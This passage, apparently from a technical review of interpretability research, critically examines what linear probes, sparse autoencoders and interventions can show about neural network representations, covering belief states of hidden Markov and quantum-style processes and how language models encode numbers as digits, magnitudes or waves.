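Nelson and colleagues use "statistical identifiability" to mean agreement between separately trained networks, and "structural identifiability" to mean that the activations match the hidden factors that produced the data. The networks could all agree and still mix those factors together.

Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover hidden factors, such as the voices of several people talking in a room, using only mixtures of them. It assumes that the factors are independent. If the mixing is linear and at most one factor follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, ICA can find the factors up to their order, sign and scale. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that no method can recover them from the mixtures alone if the mixing can be any nonlinear function. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and a related one from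 2019 as a limit on interpretability methods that use no labels.

Data can't always show which independent variables generated them. Suppose each point in a round cloud has two independent Gaussian coordinates, and we rotate each point about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. Because the cloud is round, its distribution doesn't change, so the new coordinates are also independent and Gaussian. But each new coordinate is a nonlinear mixture of the original two, and the data don't show which pair came first. The same problem arises with other independent continuous variables, since one can convert them to Gaussian ones and back.

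Linear identifiability avoids this problem because it uses more information to prove a weaker result. Training supplies the next token for each text, and that token depends on the activations only through a dot product. The theorem shows only that different networks' activations match up to a linear transformation, and those activations may not correspond to any real factors.

To recover real factors, researchers need either further assumptions or data in which the factors vary separately. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a text's sentiment and topic. If the two always change together in the data, even a method with a proven guarantee will not recover them as separate variables.

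### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Karvonen and colleagues trained on the chess and Othello networks, use sparsity as the extra assumption. In symbols, an SAE turns the activations x into a longer list of numbers z, called latents, and then into a reconstruction x̂:

z = σ(Wᵀx + b),  x̂ = Dz + c

The function σ sets most latents to zero, and each column of D is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z), where R is a penalty on active latents, often the sum of their values. Researchers then infer what each latent represents from the inputs that activate it. For example, some latents in language models respond to the Golden Gate Bridge or to Hebrew script.

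Even on the square of a and b, the penalty on the sum of latent values can change which description is recovered. If one latent stands for a and another for b, rebuilding the input (1, 1) takes both, and their values sum to 2. A third latent with a direction of length 1 along the diagonal can rebuild that point by itself, with a value of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours three latents for "only a", "only b" and "both" over two latents for a and b, although either set rebuilds every point perfectly.

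Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, showed that the choice of σ also restricts which concepts an SAE can find.

| Type of SAE | Which latents stay active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Those with positive values | Concepts that a flat boundary separates from the rest |
| JumpReLU | Those above a threshold | Concepts that a flat boundary separates from the rest |
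| TopK | The k largest | Concepts that differ in angle and have equal numbers of dimensions |

A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so, like a linear probe, it cannot pick out the two corners of the square where a XOR b is 1. A TopK SAE uses the same number of latents for every input, so it works poorly when one concept lies along a line and another fills a higher-dimensional space. Hindupur and colleagues tested these SAEs on synthetic data and on activations from real networks, and found that they missed concepts that did not fit their assumptions. A new type, SpaDE, allows for curved boundaries and varying dimensions, and found concepts that the others missed. A researcher therefore needs some idea of how a network arranges its concepts before choosing an SAE to find them.

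*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts that lie along smooth curves or surfaces, called manifolds. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, activations for the days of the week form a loop. Moving the activations from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday changes the model's predictions smoothly, so the loop affects its behaviour.

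An SAE can rebuild such a loop in two ways. A small group of latents can span the space that contains the loop, with the whole group in use all the way round, or each latent can cover one stretch, as a detector for a particular day would. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs usually mix the two, with many overlapping latents, only some of them specific to one stretch. Different sets of latents can describe the same loop equally well, which could explain why SAEs trained on the same activations often give different latents. In tests on synthetic data, Bhalla and colleagues recovered the original manifolds by grouping latents by which ones tended to be active together or to exclude each other. The groups were a better guide to the network's concepts than the individual latents.

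### Strong and weak features

SAEs are trained to minimise squared error, and the features that reduce it most are those that account for a large share of the variance in the activations. Many other methods also treat variance as a sign of importance, including principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance. But the linear freedom in the last layer includes changes of scale. Multiplying one activation by 10 and dividing the matching entry of every token vector by 10 raises that activation's variance a hundredfold without changing any prediction.

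Training makes some of these scales larger than others. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two features of 32 input bits. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and computed both outputs from the last hidden layer with a linear step. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5%. In a PCA plot, the inputs split into two clusters according to the easy feature, and the hard one had no visible effect.

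The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Hard features also have more possible encodings. A network can compute x XOR y as "x or y, but not both" or as "x without y, or y without x", which have different intermediate values. The gap disappeared only when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance due to every pattern of the four relevant bits.

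The same bias can mislead researchers who compare networks. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature. Networks trained on the same hard tasks sometimes looked less like each other than like networks trained on easy tasks. Interventions can confirm that a feature affects the output, but Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually use these same tools to choose what to change, so they may never test the weaker features.

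Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step takes encrypted values and produces an encrypted result, which decrypts to what the ordinary step would have given. A network that worked like this would follow an algorithm whose variables no practical probe could read, so a probe's failure would not be evidence that the network wasn't using that algorithm. Such computation is usually too slow to be useful, which may be one reason to expect simpler encodings in trained networks. The network would also have to decrypt its results by the last layer, where the logits must be weighted sums of the activations.

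## Hidden states of a random process: classical and quantum descriptions

The moves of an Othello game determine the board exactly, so a network can track it without uncertainty. Many other sequences depend on a hidden state that earlier tokens never fully determine. A standard description of such a sequence is a hidden Markov model, in which a system moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a visible token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can do no better than keep a probability for each hidden state and update these probabilities after every token. This list of probabilities is called the observer's belief state, though "belief" here does not mean holding a statement to be true.

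### One update in numbers

The Mess3 process has three hidden states and emits the tokens a, b and c. At each step, the system stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. State 1 emits a with probability 0.85 and each other token with probability 0.075. The same probabilities apply to state 2 with b and state 3 with c.

An observer who knows nothing gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first token is a, the probabilities become 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. Suppose the second token is b.

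| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after a | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Allowing for a possible move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Multiplied by the chance of emitting b | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| Divided by the sum, 0.163 | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

In symbols, the belief is a row of numbers η, and each token x has a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ that lists the probability of going from one state to another while emitting x. The new belief is

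η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾u)

where u is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability that the observer gave to the token before seeing it, here 16.3%.

We can plot every belief as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For Mess3, the beliefs that different sequences produce form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

### The fractal in the activations

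Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences. They calculated the correct belief for every input and fitted a linear regression from the 64 activations in the last layer to the belief's three probabilities. The regression reproduced the fractal. When they fitted it to only 20% of the inputs, it still reproduced the fractal on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression mapped every input to the centre of the triangle.

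In Mess3, the belief and the next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other, so this result could mean only that the network predicts the next token well. A second process, which emits two random bits followed by their XOR, separates the two, because many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. The regression failed on the last layer, which only has to supply the next token, but worked on the combined activations of all layers. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, and matched distances between next-token predictions with an R² of 0.31. The network therefore kept information about tokens after the next one.

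### Models with negative numbers

The entries of a hidden Markov model are probabilities, so none of them can be negative. A generalized hidden Markov model (GHMM) drops this requirement. It still has a starting row η, a matrix for each token and a fixed column u, and the probability of a sequence is still a product:

P(x₁x₂…xₙ) = ηT⁽ˣ¹⁾T⁽ˣ²⁾…T⁽ˣⁿ⁾u

The update rule is the same, but only these products have to be valid probabilities. The entries of η need not be the probabilities of any events.

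This leaves the coordinates of the hidden space open. Take any invertible matrix S, and replace η by ηS⁻¹, each T⁽ˣ⁾ by ST⁽ˣ⁾S⁻¹, and u by Su. For two tokens, the product becomes

(ηS⁻¹)(ST⁽ˣ¹⁾S⁻¹)(ST⁽ˣ²⁾S⁻¹)(Su) = ηT⁽ˣ¹⁾T⁽ˣ²⁾u

because each S⁻¹ cancels the S next to it. The same happens for any length, so no amount of data can distinguish the two models. Their beliefs differ by the factor S⁻¹. An affine probe, which computes weighted sums plus constants, can absorb this factor into its weights, as a linear probe does with the similar freedom in a language model's last layer. At best, then, an affine probe identifies a class of generators.

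Riechers and Elliott (2025), in *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models*, showed that this class includes models with quantum memory, such as a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit. Every quantum model with a d-dimensional memory has an equivalent GHMM with at most d² real dimensions, so four are enough for a qubit (d = 2). Two models generate the same process exactly when they reduce to the same smallest GHMM in a standard set of coordinates. Two one-qubit models generate the same process if they give the same probabilities for all seven-token sequences.

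If the smallest GHMM for a process has n dimensions, a quantum model of that process needs at least √n dimensions. Only some processes reach this bound.

### Mess3, Bloch Walk and Moon

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on processes that need different kinds of generator. Mess3 has a classical model with three states. Bloch Walk, which has four tokens, can be generated with one qubit of memory, but no finite hidden Markov model generates it exactly. The Moon process has no finite classical or quantum model, but a three-dimensional GHMM generates it. Riechers et al. call such a generator "post-quantum".

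The three kinds of model allow different sets of beliefs. With three classical states, the beliefs lie in a triangle, and only its corners represent certainty. The state of a qubit is a point in the Bloch ball, and every point on the ball's surface represents certainty. The beliefs for Bloch Walk lie on a flat disc through the ball's centre. The beliefs for Moon lie on curves that fit neither the classical nor the qubit description.

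Riechers and colleagues trained transformers with four layers of 64 activations on sequences of eight tokens. They also trained LSTMs of the same size, which read a sequence one token at a time. For each network, they concatenated the activations of all layers and fitted an affine map from them to the beliefs of the smallest GHMM, giving more weight to more likely sequences.

They made two comparisons, one using the same networks before training and the other using the trained networks but replacing the target with the beliefs of an order-3 Markov model. This model is a classical approximation that predicts from only the last three tokens. For Bloch Walk it has 4³ = 64 states, which matches the 64 activations in each layer.

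The fit to the smallest GHMM had the lowest error in every case. For Bloch Walk, this error fell by more than 80% early in training, while the fit to the order-3 model stayed poor throughout. The table shows how well the angles between pairs of recovered beliefs matched those between each model's beliefs.

| Process | Smallest exact model | R² for smallest GHMM | R² for order-3 model |
|---|---|---|---|
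| Mess3 | Classical, three states | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | Quantum, one qubit | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon | Post-quantum, three dimensions | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

The angles add little independent evidence, because Riechers and colleagues measured them after fitting the affine map, and a map with a small error will nearly always give the right angles. Vanilla recurrent networks and gated recurrent units (GRUs) gave similar results. Riechers and colleagues concluded that the networks were "discovering the genuinely quantum nature of the minimal representation".

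### Was the quantum description recovered?

The order-3 model is a weak basis for comparison. It also fit worse on Mess3, where both models are classical, so its worse fit on Bloch Walk does not count against classical descriptions in general. Three tokens fully determine this model's state, so from then on its distinct belief vectors are orthogonal. To match them, a network would have to keep every recent three-token history linearly distinct, which is unnecessary if many histories lead to similar predictions. The comparison shows that the networks fit a small exact model better than a large approximate one.

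The claim that no finite classical model generates Bloch Walk also applies only to sequences of unlimited length, and these networks were given at most eight tokens. A classical model that stores the whole sequence would be exact, although it would have to distinguish 65,536 histories of eight tokens. On this data, the quantum model's advantage is therefore that it is smaller.

Nor does the smaller model require anything physically quantum. Two real coordinates, b₁ and b₂, locate a belief on the Bloch Walk disc. With the settings that Riechers and colleagues used, the matrices give these probabilities for the next token:

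P(0) = 0.25 + 0.069b₁,  P(1) = 0.25 − 0.069b₁
P(2) = 0.25 + 0.069b₂,  P(3) = 0.25 − 0.069b₂

Both coordinates start at zero. If the first token is 0, b₁ rises to 0.275 and the chance of another 0 rises from 25% to 26.9%. This is all arithmetic with real numbers, which any neural network can do.

These equations also give a simpler reason why the probe succeeded. Up to scale, b₁ is the difference between the probabilities of 0 and 1, and b₂ is the difference between those of 2 and 3. A transformer produces the logarithm of P(0)/P(1) as a weighted sum of its final activations. Since all four probabilities stay between 0.18 and 0.32, this logarithm is proportional to b₁ to within 3%. A transformer that predicts Bloch Walk well must therefore contain the qubit's coordinates in almost linear form, however it computes them.

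A fourth process, FRDN, gives stronger evidence that networks represent more than the next-token prediction. It has a quantum model with a three-dimensional memory. Because it emits only two tokens, a single number gives the prediction for the next one, but its beliefs have three free coordinates. All four types of network fitted these beliefs better than the order-3 model, and better than untrained networks did.

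A fair comparison of classical and quantum descriptions would use two exact models of the same process, one of each kind. Riechers and Elliott describe a process that has both. It has four tokens, never emits the same token twice in a row, and chooses among the other three with equal probability. A classical model needs four states, one for each possible last token. A quantum model needs only one qubit, using four of its possible states to represent the last token. The smallest generalized hidden Markov model (GHMM) has four dimensions.

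An affine probe could not distinguish the classical description from the quantum one, even in a perfectly trained network. The four classical states are the corners of a tetrahedron, and so are the four qubit states inside the Bloch ball. One affine map takes each corner of the first tetrahedron to the matching corner of the second, so a probe for either description can be converted into a probe for the other.

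Riechers and colleagues partly accept this point, noting that the geometry depends only on the process and that a network "never sees the choice of generator representation". They also say that neural networks will not replace quantum computers, since a model with N qubits may need as many as 4ᴺ real dimensions. Their experiments support a linear description of each process, unique up to a change of coordinates. Whether that description has a finite classical or quantum version is a mathematical fact about the process, which one can prove without training a network.

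### One joint belief or several separate ones

An affine probe ignores any activity it does not read, so its success cannot show that a network uses the smallest possible number of dimensions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested this by counting the dimensions directly. They ran three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks side by side and turned each combination of outputs into a single token, giving 432 possible tokens. Nothing in the data marked a token as the combined output of five separate processes.

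An ideal predictor could keep one joint belief, which varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or five separate beliefs, which together vary in 5 × 2 = 10. The two descriptions are equivalent here because the processes are independent. A linear map turns the joint belief into the separate ones, and multiplying the separate ones together gives back the joint belief. A linear probe for the separate beliefs would therefore succeed on a network that used either description. The probe did succeed, and Shai and colleagues write that this "leaves open" which description the network uses.

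The number of dimensions distinguished the two descriptions more clearly. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, close to the 10 expected for separate beliefs and far below the 135 expected for a joint belief. The directions for different processes were also nearly at right angles. Larger networks, with 480 activations per layer and ample room for the joint belief, gave similar results. The count shows that the joint belief, at its natural scale, is not the main structure in the activations. It does not rule out weaker traces of a joint belief, because variance can understate features that a network uses.

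Shai and colleagues then sometimes replaced a token with a random one. Observers cannot tell which tokens are random, so their beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and tracking a separate belief for each process loses information. The networks' activations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, then expanded into more dimensions later, especially when the noise was high. Early in training, a network may therefore follow the simpler description, with separate beliefs, even though it is no longer equivalent to the joint one.

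### How a network reaches its belief

Each belief is computed recursively from the one before, but a transformer layer processes all the tokens at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined the activations of one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 to see how they handle this mismatch. The final activations formed the expected fractal, but the activations halfway through the layer, after the attention step, formed a different one.

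They explained the intermediate fractal as a sum of separate corrections, one for each token:

r = π + Σₛ [P(current state | token s) − π]

Here π is the belief before any tokens, and each bracket is the change in belief that token s would cause if it were the only token. For the tokens a and b in the earlier example, the sum gives 0.514, 0.630 and −0.145, while the correct belief is 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052. Because one entry is negative, the intermediate result is not a set of probabilities. The second half of the layer, an MLP, then transforms this result into the correct belief.

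The account also predicts how attention fades with distance. If p is the probability of moving to each of the other states, the effect of a token n steps back should shrink as (1 − 3p)ⁿ, and the attention weights shrank at this rate. When p exceeds 1/3, 1 − 3p is negative, so the effect must alternate in sign. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one attention head should not be enough. Piotrowski and colleagues found that networks with one head performed worse here, while networks with two heads used one for the positive effects and the other for the negative ones. The formula fitted best when each state's favoured token had a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and deviations grew outside that range.

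The transformer ends up with nearly the right beliefs, but the steps it takes differ from Bayesian updates. A regression on the last layer alone would have suggested that it performs Bayesian updates.

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for similar beliefs in language models that had never trained on the processes. They prompted the models with long sequences from hidden Markov models. In Qwen-3-1.7B, linear regression recovered the ideal observer's belief almost perfectly from the earliest layers onward, given enough dimensions. To test whether the model used this belief, they ran interchange interventions between pairs of sequences.

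In a process with noisy tokens and slowly changing states, the probe already worked in the first few layers, but interventions succeeded only in later layers. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the probe also worked well, but interventions failed in every layer.

Dai and colleagues compared several candidate algorithms in the same way. In the noisy process, a probe could easily read the prediction of a rule that uses only the last token, but editing that prediction had almost no effect. Edits based on a rule that weighs the last four tokens had the strongest effect. Dai and colleagues concluded that language models approximate the ideal belief from a short window of recent tokens. However, the researchers represented the four-token rule by its predicted logits, which are close to the model's output. This may explain part of the rule's advantage over algorithms whose internal states are further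 from the output.

### Beliefs or rearranged inputs

A powerful probe can do a task by itself, so it may find a belief in a network that has only kept its inputs. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, call this the "readout fallacy". They argue that a network represents a belief in the strong sense only if its activations contain the belief and discard the details of the input that do not affect it.

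They tested this with two nonlinear probes, one for the correct probabilities and one for the original inputs. The networks had learned tasks that earlier researchers had used as evidence for probabilistic representations. In one task, two groups of 50 simulated neurons respond to the same hidden quantity with varying strength, and the network estimates that quantity. In another, the network estimates the sum of two such quantities. Kalburge and Lengyel compared these networks with a "copycat", whose hidden layer repeats its input, and with a benchmark built to store only the correct probabilities.

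The probes recovered the probabilities fairly well from the trained networks. But they also recovered the inputs about as well from these networks as from the copycat, so the networks had mostly rearranged their inputs. *Distinguishing probabilistic from non-probabilistic neural representations* (NeurIPS 2025) reports the same result for these two tasks. Kalburge and Lengyel also trained recurrent networks to track a changing quantity from noisy measurements. These networks discarded some information about past measurements, but less than an ideal tracker would, and the correct probabilities were harder to recover from them than from either benchmark. Cutting the hidden layer from 13 units to 5 did not change the outcome.

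Kalburge and Lengyel also define a weaker standard, which allows a network to keep other information as long as a linear probe can read the belief. Their networks did not consistently meet it, but the Mess3 and Bloch Walk networks came close. This may be because Kalburge and Lengyel trained their networks to give a single best estimate, while a network that predicts tokens has to output a probability for each one. For Mess3 and Bloch Walk, those probabilities alone determine the belief.

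## Numbers in language models: digits, magnitudes or waves

Large language models learn to represent numbers from ordinary text, and researchers have described these representations in at least four ways. The table shows how 37 would be encoded under each description.

| Description | 37 becomes | Numbers close to 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Point on a line | 37 | 36 and 38 |
| Logarithm (base 2) | 5.21 | Those with a similar ratio, so 370 is as far from 407 as 37 is from 40.7 |
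| Base-10 digits | 3 and 7 | Those that share a digit, such as 87 |
| Angles on circles of period 10 and 100 | 252° and 133.2° | 47 and 87 on the first circle, 36 and 38 on the second |

A circle of period 10 returns to its start every 10 numbers, so each step is 36°. The angle for 37 is 252°, and dividing by 36 gives the last digit, 7. On a circle of period 100, each step is 3.6°. The angle for 37 is 133.2°, and dividing by 3.6 gives 37, so the first digit is 3. Conversely, the digits 3 and 7 give 37, which determines both angles. The two circles therefore carry the same information as the two digits. An exact reading of the period-100 circle would be enough by itself, but a reading that is 10° off misses by almost 3. The period-10 circle corrects such errors because its points are 36° apart.

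A linear probe can hardly distinguish these two descriptions. Suppose a network stores the period-100 circle, and a researcher trains a probe to place the tens digit on its own circle, with 3 at 108°. The best linear probe rotates the stored circle back by 16.2°, the average shift that the last digit causes. This moves 37 from 133.2° to 117°, where the nearest digit is 3. The probe's error never exceeds 16.2°, and it would have to exceed 18° to give the wrong digit. The probe therefore reads every tens digit correctly, even though the network does not store the tens digit separately.

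### Reading digits

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the mistakes that models make in arithmetic. When a model gets 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833 wrong, it is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. In Llama 3 8B, which has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, about 80% of the errors in sums of four to eight numbers affected only one digit. If the errors came from noise on a number line, the wrong answers would mostly be close to the correct one.

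They then gave the numbers from 1 to 2,000 to this model and to Mistral 7B, which reads one digit per token. For each digit, they trained a linear probe to map the activations to a circle and tested it on held-out numbers. In base 10, the probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In most other bases accuracy stayed below 20%, though it was higher in base 5. When they trained a probe to map the whole value to a single circle, accuracy was under 1%.

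The comparison between bases is informative because bases 11, 13 and 14 need about as many digits as base 10 and are tested with the same kind of probe. The failure on the whole value is weaker evidence because that probe has to find the exact point on a circle of 2,000, where neighbours are 0.18° apart, while a base-10 digit probe can be almost 18° off and still be right. The activations could therefore hold a good estimate of the value and still fail the test. The success in base 10 also isn't evidence for digits over waves, because circles with periods of 10, 100 and 1,000 would produce the same result.

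### Reading magnitude

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, looked for a number's size instead. They gave LLaMA-2 and Mistral models addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. The predictions of linear probes correlated strongly with the true values in every layer, and nonlinear probes did no better. To keep the regression stable, they trained every probe to predict log₂ x rather than the number x itself, so "linearly" in the title means that a weighted sum of activations gives the number's logarithm.

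The strong correlations are also less impressive than they look, because the data contained equally many numbers of each length. If the numbers of a given length are evenly spread, length alone explains about 99% of the variance in the logarithm, so a probe that recovered only the length would still produce a strong correlation. Zhu and colleagues compared their probes with control probes trained on random numbers of the same length as the inputs. The control probes had larger errors, so the activations encode more than length. Still, in every layer, fewer than half of the original probes' predictions came within 1% of the true number.

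Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) applied the same kind of probe to numbers in different notations, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10², in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*. On artificial prompts, one probe for both notations explained over 99.8% of the variance in log-magnitude in Mistral 7B. Its median error was 2.3%. For 37, that is an error of 0.85, which is too large to distinguish 37 reliably from 36 or 38. On text from scientific papers, the variance explained fell to 51% and the median error rose to 19%.

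The two notations also share less than the joint probe's results suggest. One direction works for both, but training a probe on only one notation does not recover it. A probe trained only on ordinary decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on ordinary decimals.

### Reading waves

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, tested several descriptions on the same data. They took the input embeddings (the vectors a model looks up for each token) of the numbers 0 to 999 in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. They trained four probes to identify a number from its embedding, based on a line, a logarithm, binary digits or a mixture of sine waves, and tested them on numbers left out of the probes' training. The sine-wave probe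 was right almost every time in every model except OLMo 2 32B. That model's embeddings show little sign of waves, although it gets only 0.05% of additions wrong.

This comparison is fairer than testing one description alone, but it leaves out base-10 digits, the closest alternative to waves. It also counts only exact answers, so the line and logarithm probes had to predict each number from 0 to 999 to within half a unit. Kadlčík and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the structure in advance.

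A follow-up, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* by Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), trained sine-wave probes on activations from six models reading ordinary text. The probes were more than 90% accurate in most layers. The embeddings of all eight models compared had the same 63 strongest frequencies.

Their results for numbers too long for one token depended heavily on the tool. From the activations at the last token of such a number, the sine-wave probe recovered the token before it 99% of the time. TunedLens, a general-purpose method that translates activations into predicted tokens, recovered it at most about 50% of the time. A researcher using only TunedLens would have concluded that the model had largely dropped the earlier part of the number.

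Waves can also appear where there is no useful representation. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of every pretrained model they checked, and the same peaks in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They then trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on identical text and used linear probes to read the last digit. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes scored 85 on a transformer and about 0 on an LSTM, although the LSTM had the higher peak at period 10.

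A peak requires the average vectors for numbers ending in 0, 1, 2 and so on to differ. But numbers that share a last digit may also vary widely in the directions in which these averages differ, so that the ten groups overlap and no straight boundary separates them. Fu and colleagues proved that a linear probe needs some power at these frequencies to beat chance, but that no amount of power guarantees it will.

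They also trained networks on addition written in different bases. Probes could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 from the embeddings of networks trained in base 10, and remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 from those trained in base 15. The periods in these networks came from the way the numbers were written, which makes it even harder to treat waves and digits as opposing answers.

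### Global geometry and local decoding

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) proposed a way to reconcile logarithmic and linear findings. A logarithmic scale is curved overall but nearly straight over short stretches. Suppose a network stores log₂ n, and a linear probe for n is exactly right at 30 and 40. The probe gives 37.3 for 37, so the encoding looks linear in that range, but it gives 152 for 1,000.

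Cacioli measured the overall shape by collecting activations for 26 numbers in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and computing the distances between all 325 pairs. Logarithmic distances matched these better than linear ones in all 16 of the later layers examined in each model. In Llama's best layers, a logarithmic scale explained 83–88% of the variance in the distances, while a linear scale explained 14–32%. When Cacioli separated the contributions of magnitude and digit structure, log-magnitude contributed 55–63% and the number of digits contributed 8–15%.

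The point about curvature is correct, but the conflict it resolves was partly a misunderstanding. Cacioli describes Zhu and colleagues as finding a linear scale, even though their probes already predicted the logarithm.

The analysis also doesn't show whether the models represent numbers as magnitudes rather than as digits or waves. "Digit structure" here means how many digits a number has, which is 2 for 37, not the digits themselves. The 26 numbers were 1 to 9, 15, and sixteen multiples of 10. All multiples of 10 have the same last digit and sit at the same point on circles of period 2, 5 and 10, so the distances between them cannot reveal those circles. Cacioli planned to look for periodic patterns only if the smooth curves explained less than 20% of the variance. They always explained at least 68%, so Cacioli never ran the search.

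Each measure therefore favours a different property of the encoding. A correlation across several orders of magnitude can be high if the encoding gives a good estimate of size, and it barely depends on the last digit. High exact-match accuracy requires fine detail, which digits and circles provide. A network that stored a rough logarithm alongside several circles could be consistent with all these groups' results, and a comparison of distances would mostly show whichever part had the larger variance.

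Methods that do not start from a chosen variable also leave the question open. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders produced latents that respond selectively to numeric magnitude, but none whose activation rises steadily with it. The model could still represent magnitude on a scale, because a curved scale would produce this result if several latents each covered one stretch of it.

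### Changing the number

The accuracies across bases, the comparison of four embedding probes, the R² of 0.998 and the logarithmic distances all come from decoding alone. Other experiments changed the activations and checked the model's answer.

The broadest comparison of shapes is in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* by Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025). They fitted the activations for numbers from 0 to 99 with a "generalized helix", a line combined with circles of four periods:

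h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100]

Here C is a fitted matrix that turns this list into activations. To test the fit, they gave GPT-J a problem with a different number in place of a, replaced that number's activations with the fitted ones for a, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer to the original problem rose. They repeated this with the circles alone, with a polynomial up to a⁹, and with the nine directions of greatest variance (PCA). The table gives the largest rise in any layer, as a percentage of the largest rise from inserting the real activations for a.

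| Task | Helix | Circles | Polynomial | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 37% | 74% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 39% | 83% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 83% | 96% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 62% | 85% |
| a mod 2 | 113% | 114% | 90% | 102% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 44% | 71% |

A polynomial of this degree can follow a line or a logarithm fairly closely, but it cannot repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers across the whole range. Its low score on addition is therefore good evidence that the model uses more than magnitude to add. For division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, the polynomial does about as well as the circles, and PCA does better than either, so the best description of a number may depend on the operation.

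The helix is consistent with a representation by digits. Any pattern that repeats every 2, 5 or 10 numbers depends only on the last digit, and the period-100 circle is almost the same as a circle for the tens digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not include separate digits among the alternatives they compared with the helix. Small networks trained on modular arithmetic also learn circles, and there too more than one algorithm can use them.

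Levy and Geva edited the digits of a number x in the prompt "x + 0 =". They reversed the activations along the two directions of one digit's probe, which should shift that digit by 5 and turn 375 into 325. Llama gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, and about half of its answers were close to it. An edit along a linear magnitude direction produced its target number in under 1% of cases. They also scaled the digit edits up 19-fold in case the model had other, redundant encodings of the number, which they accept is possible. Their edit cannot distinguish a digit encoding from a wave encoding, because half a turn on a period-100 circle adds 50, which also shifts the tens digit by 5.

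Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral's activations along a magnitude direction, and the answer became larger in up to 73% of cases. Any larger answer counted as a success, so the result shows that the direction affects the answer, but not that it sets the exact value. Another of their experiments suggests that the model uses digits. They inserted activations from 9999 at the last digit of 5678. A probe could read the whole value 9999 from the inserted activations, but the model did the addition as if the number were 5679.

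Cacioli found a similar gap between layers when Llama compared two quantities. In an early layer, pushing along the magnitude direction shifted the answers about four times as much as pushing along random directions. In the late layer where the logarithmic geometry was strongest, it shifted them only 1.2 times as much. The direction is uncertain because it came from fitting 4,096 weights to 26 numbers, and many other directions would have fitted equally well.

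Interventions give narrower support for waves than decoding does. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of four numbers that their probe misread in Llama 3 1B, and the error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. Štefánik and colleagues steered activations towards the sine-wave pattern for the correct answer and fixed up to 30% of a model's multiplication errors and 42% of its division errors. Neither group tried the same repair with a digit or logarithmic pattern, which might also have worked.

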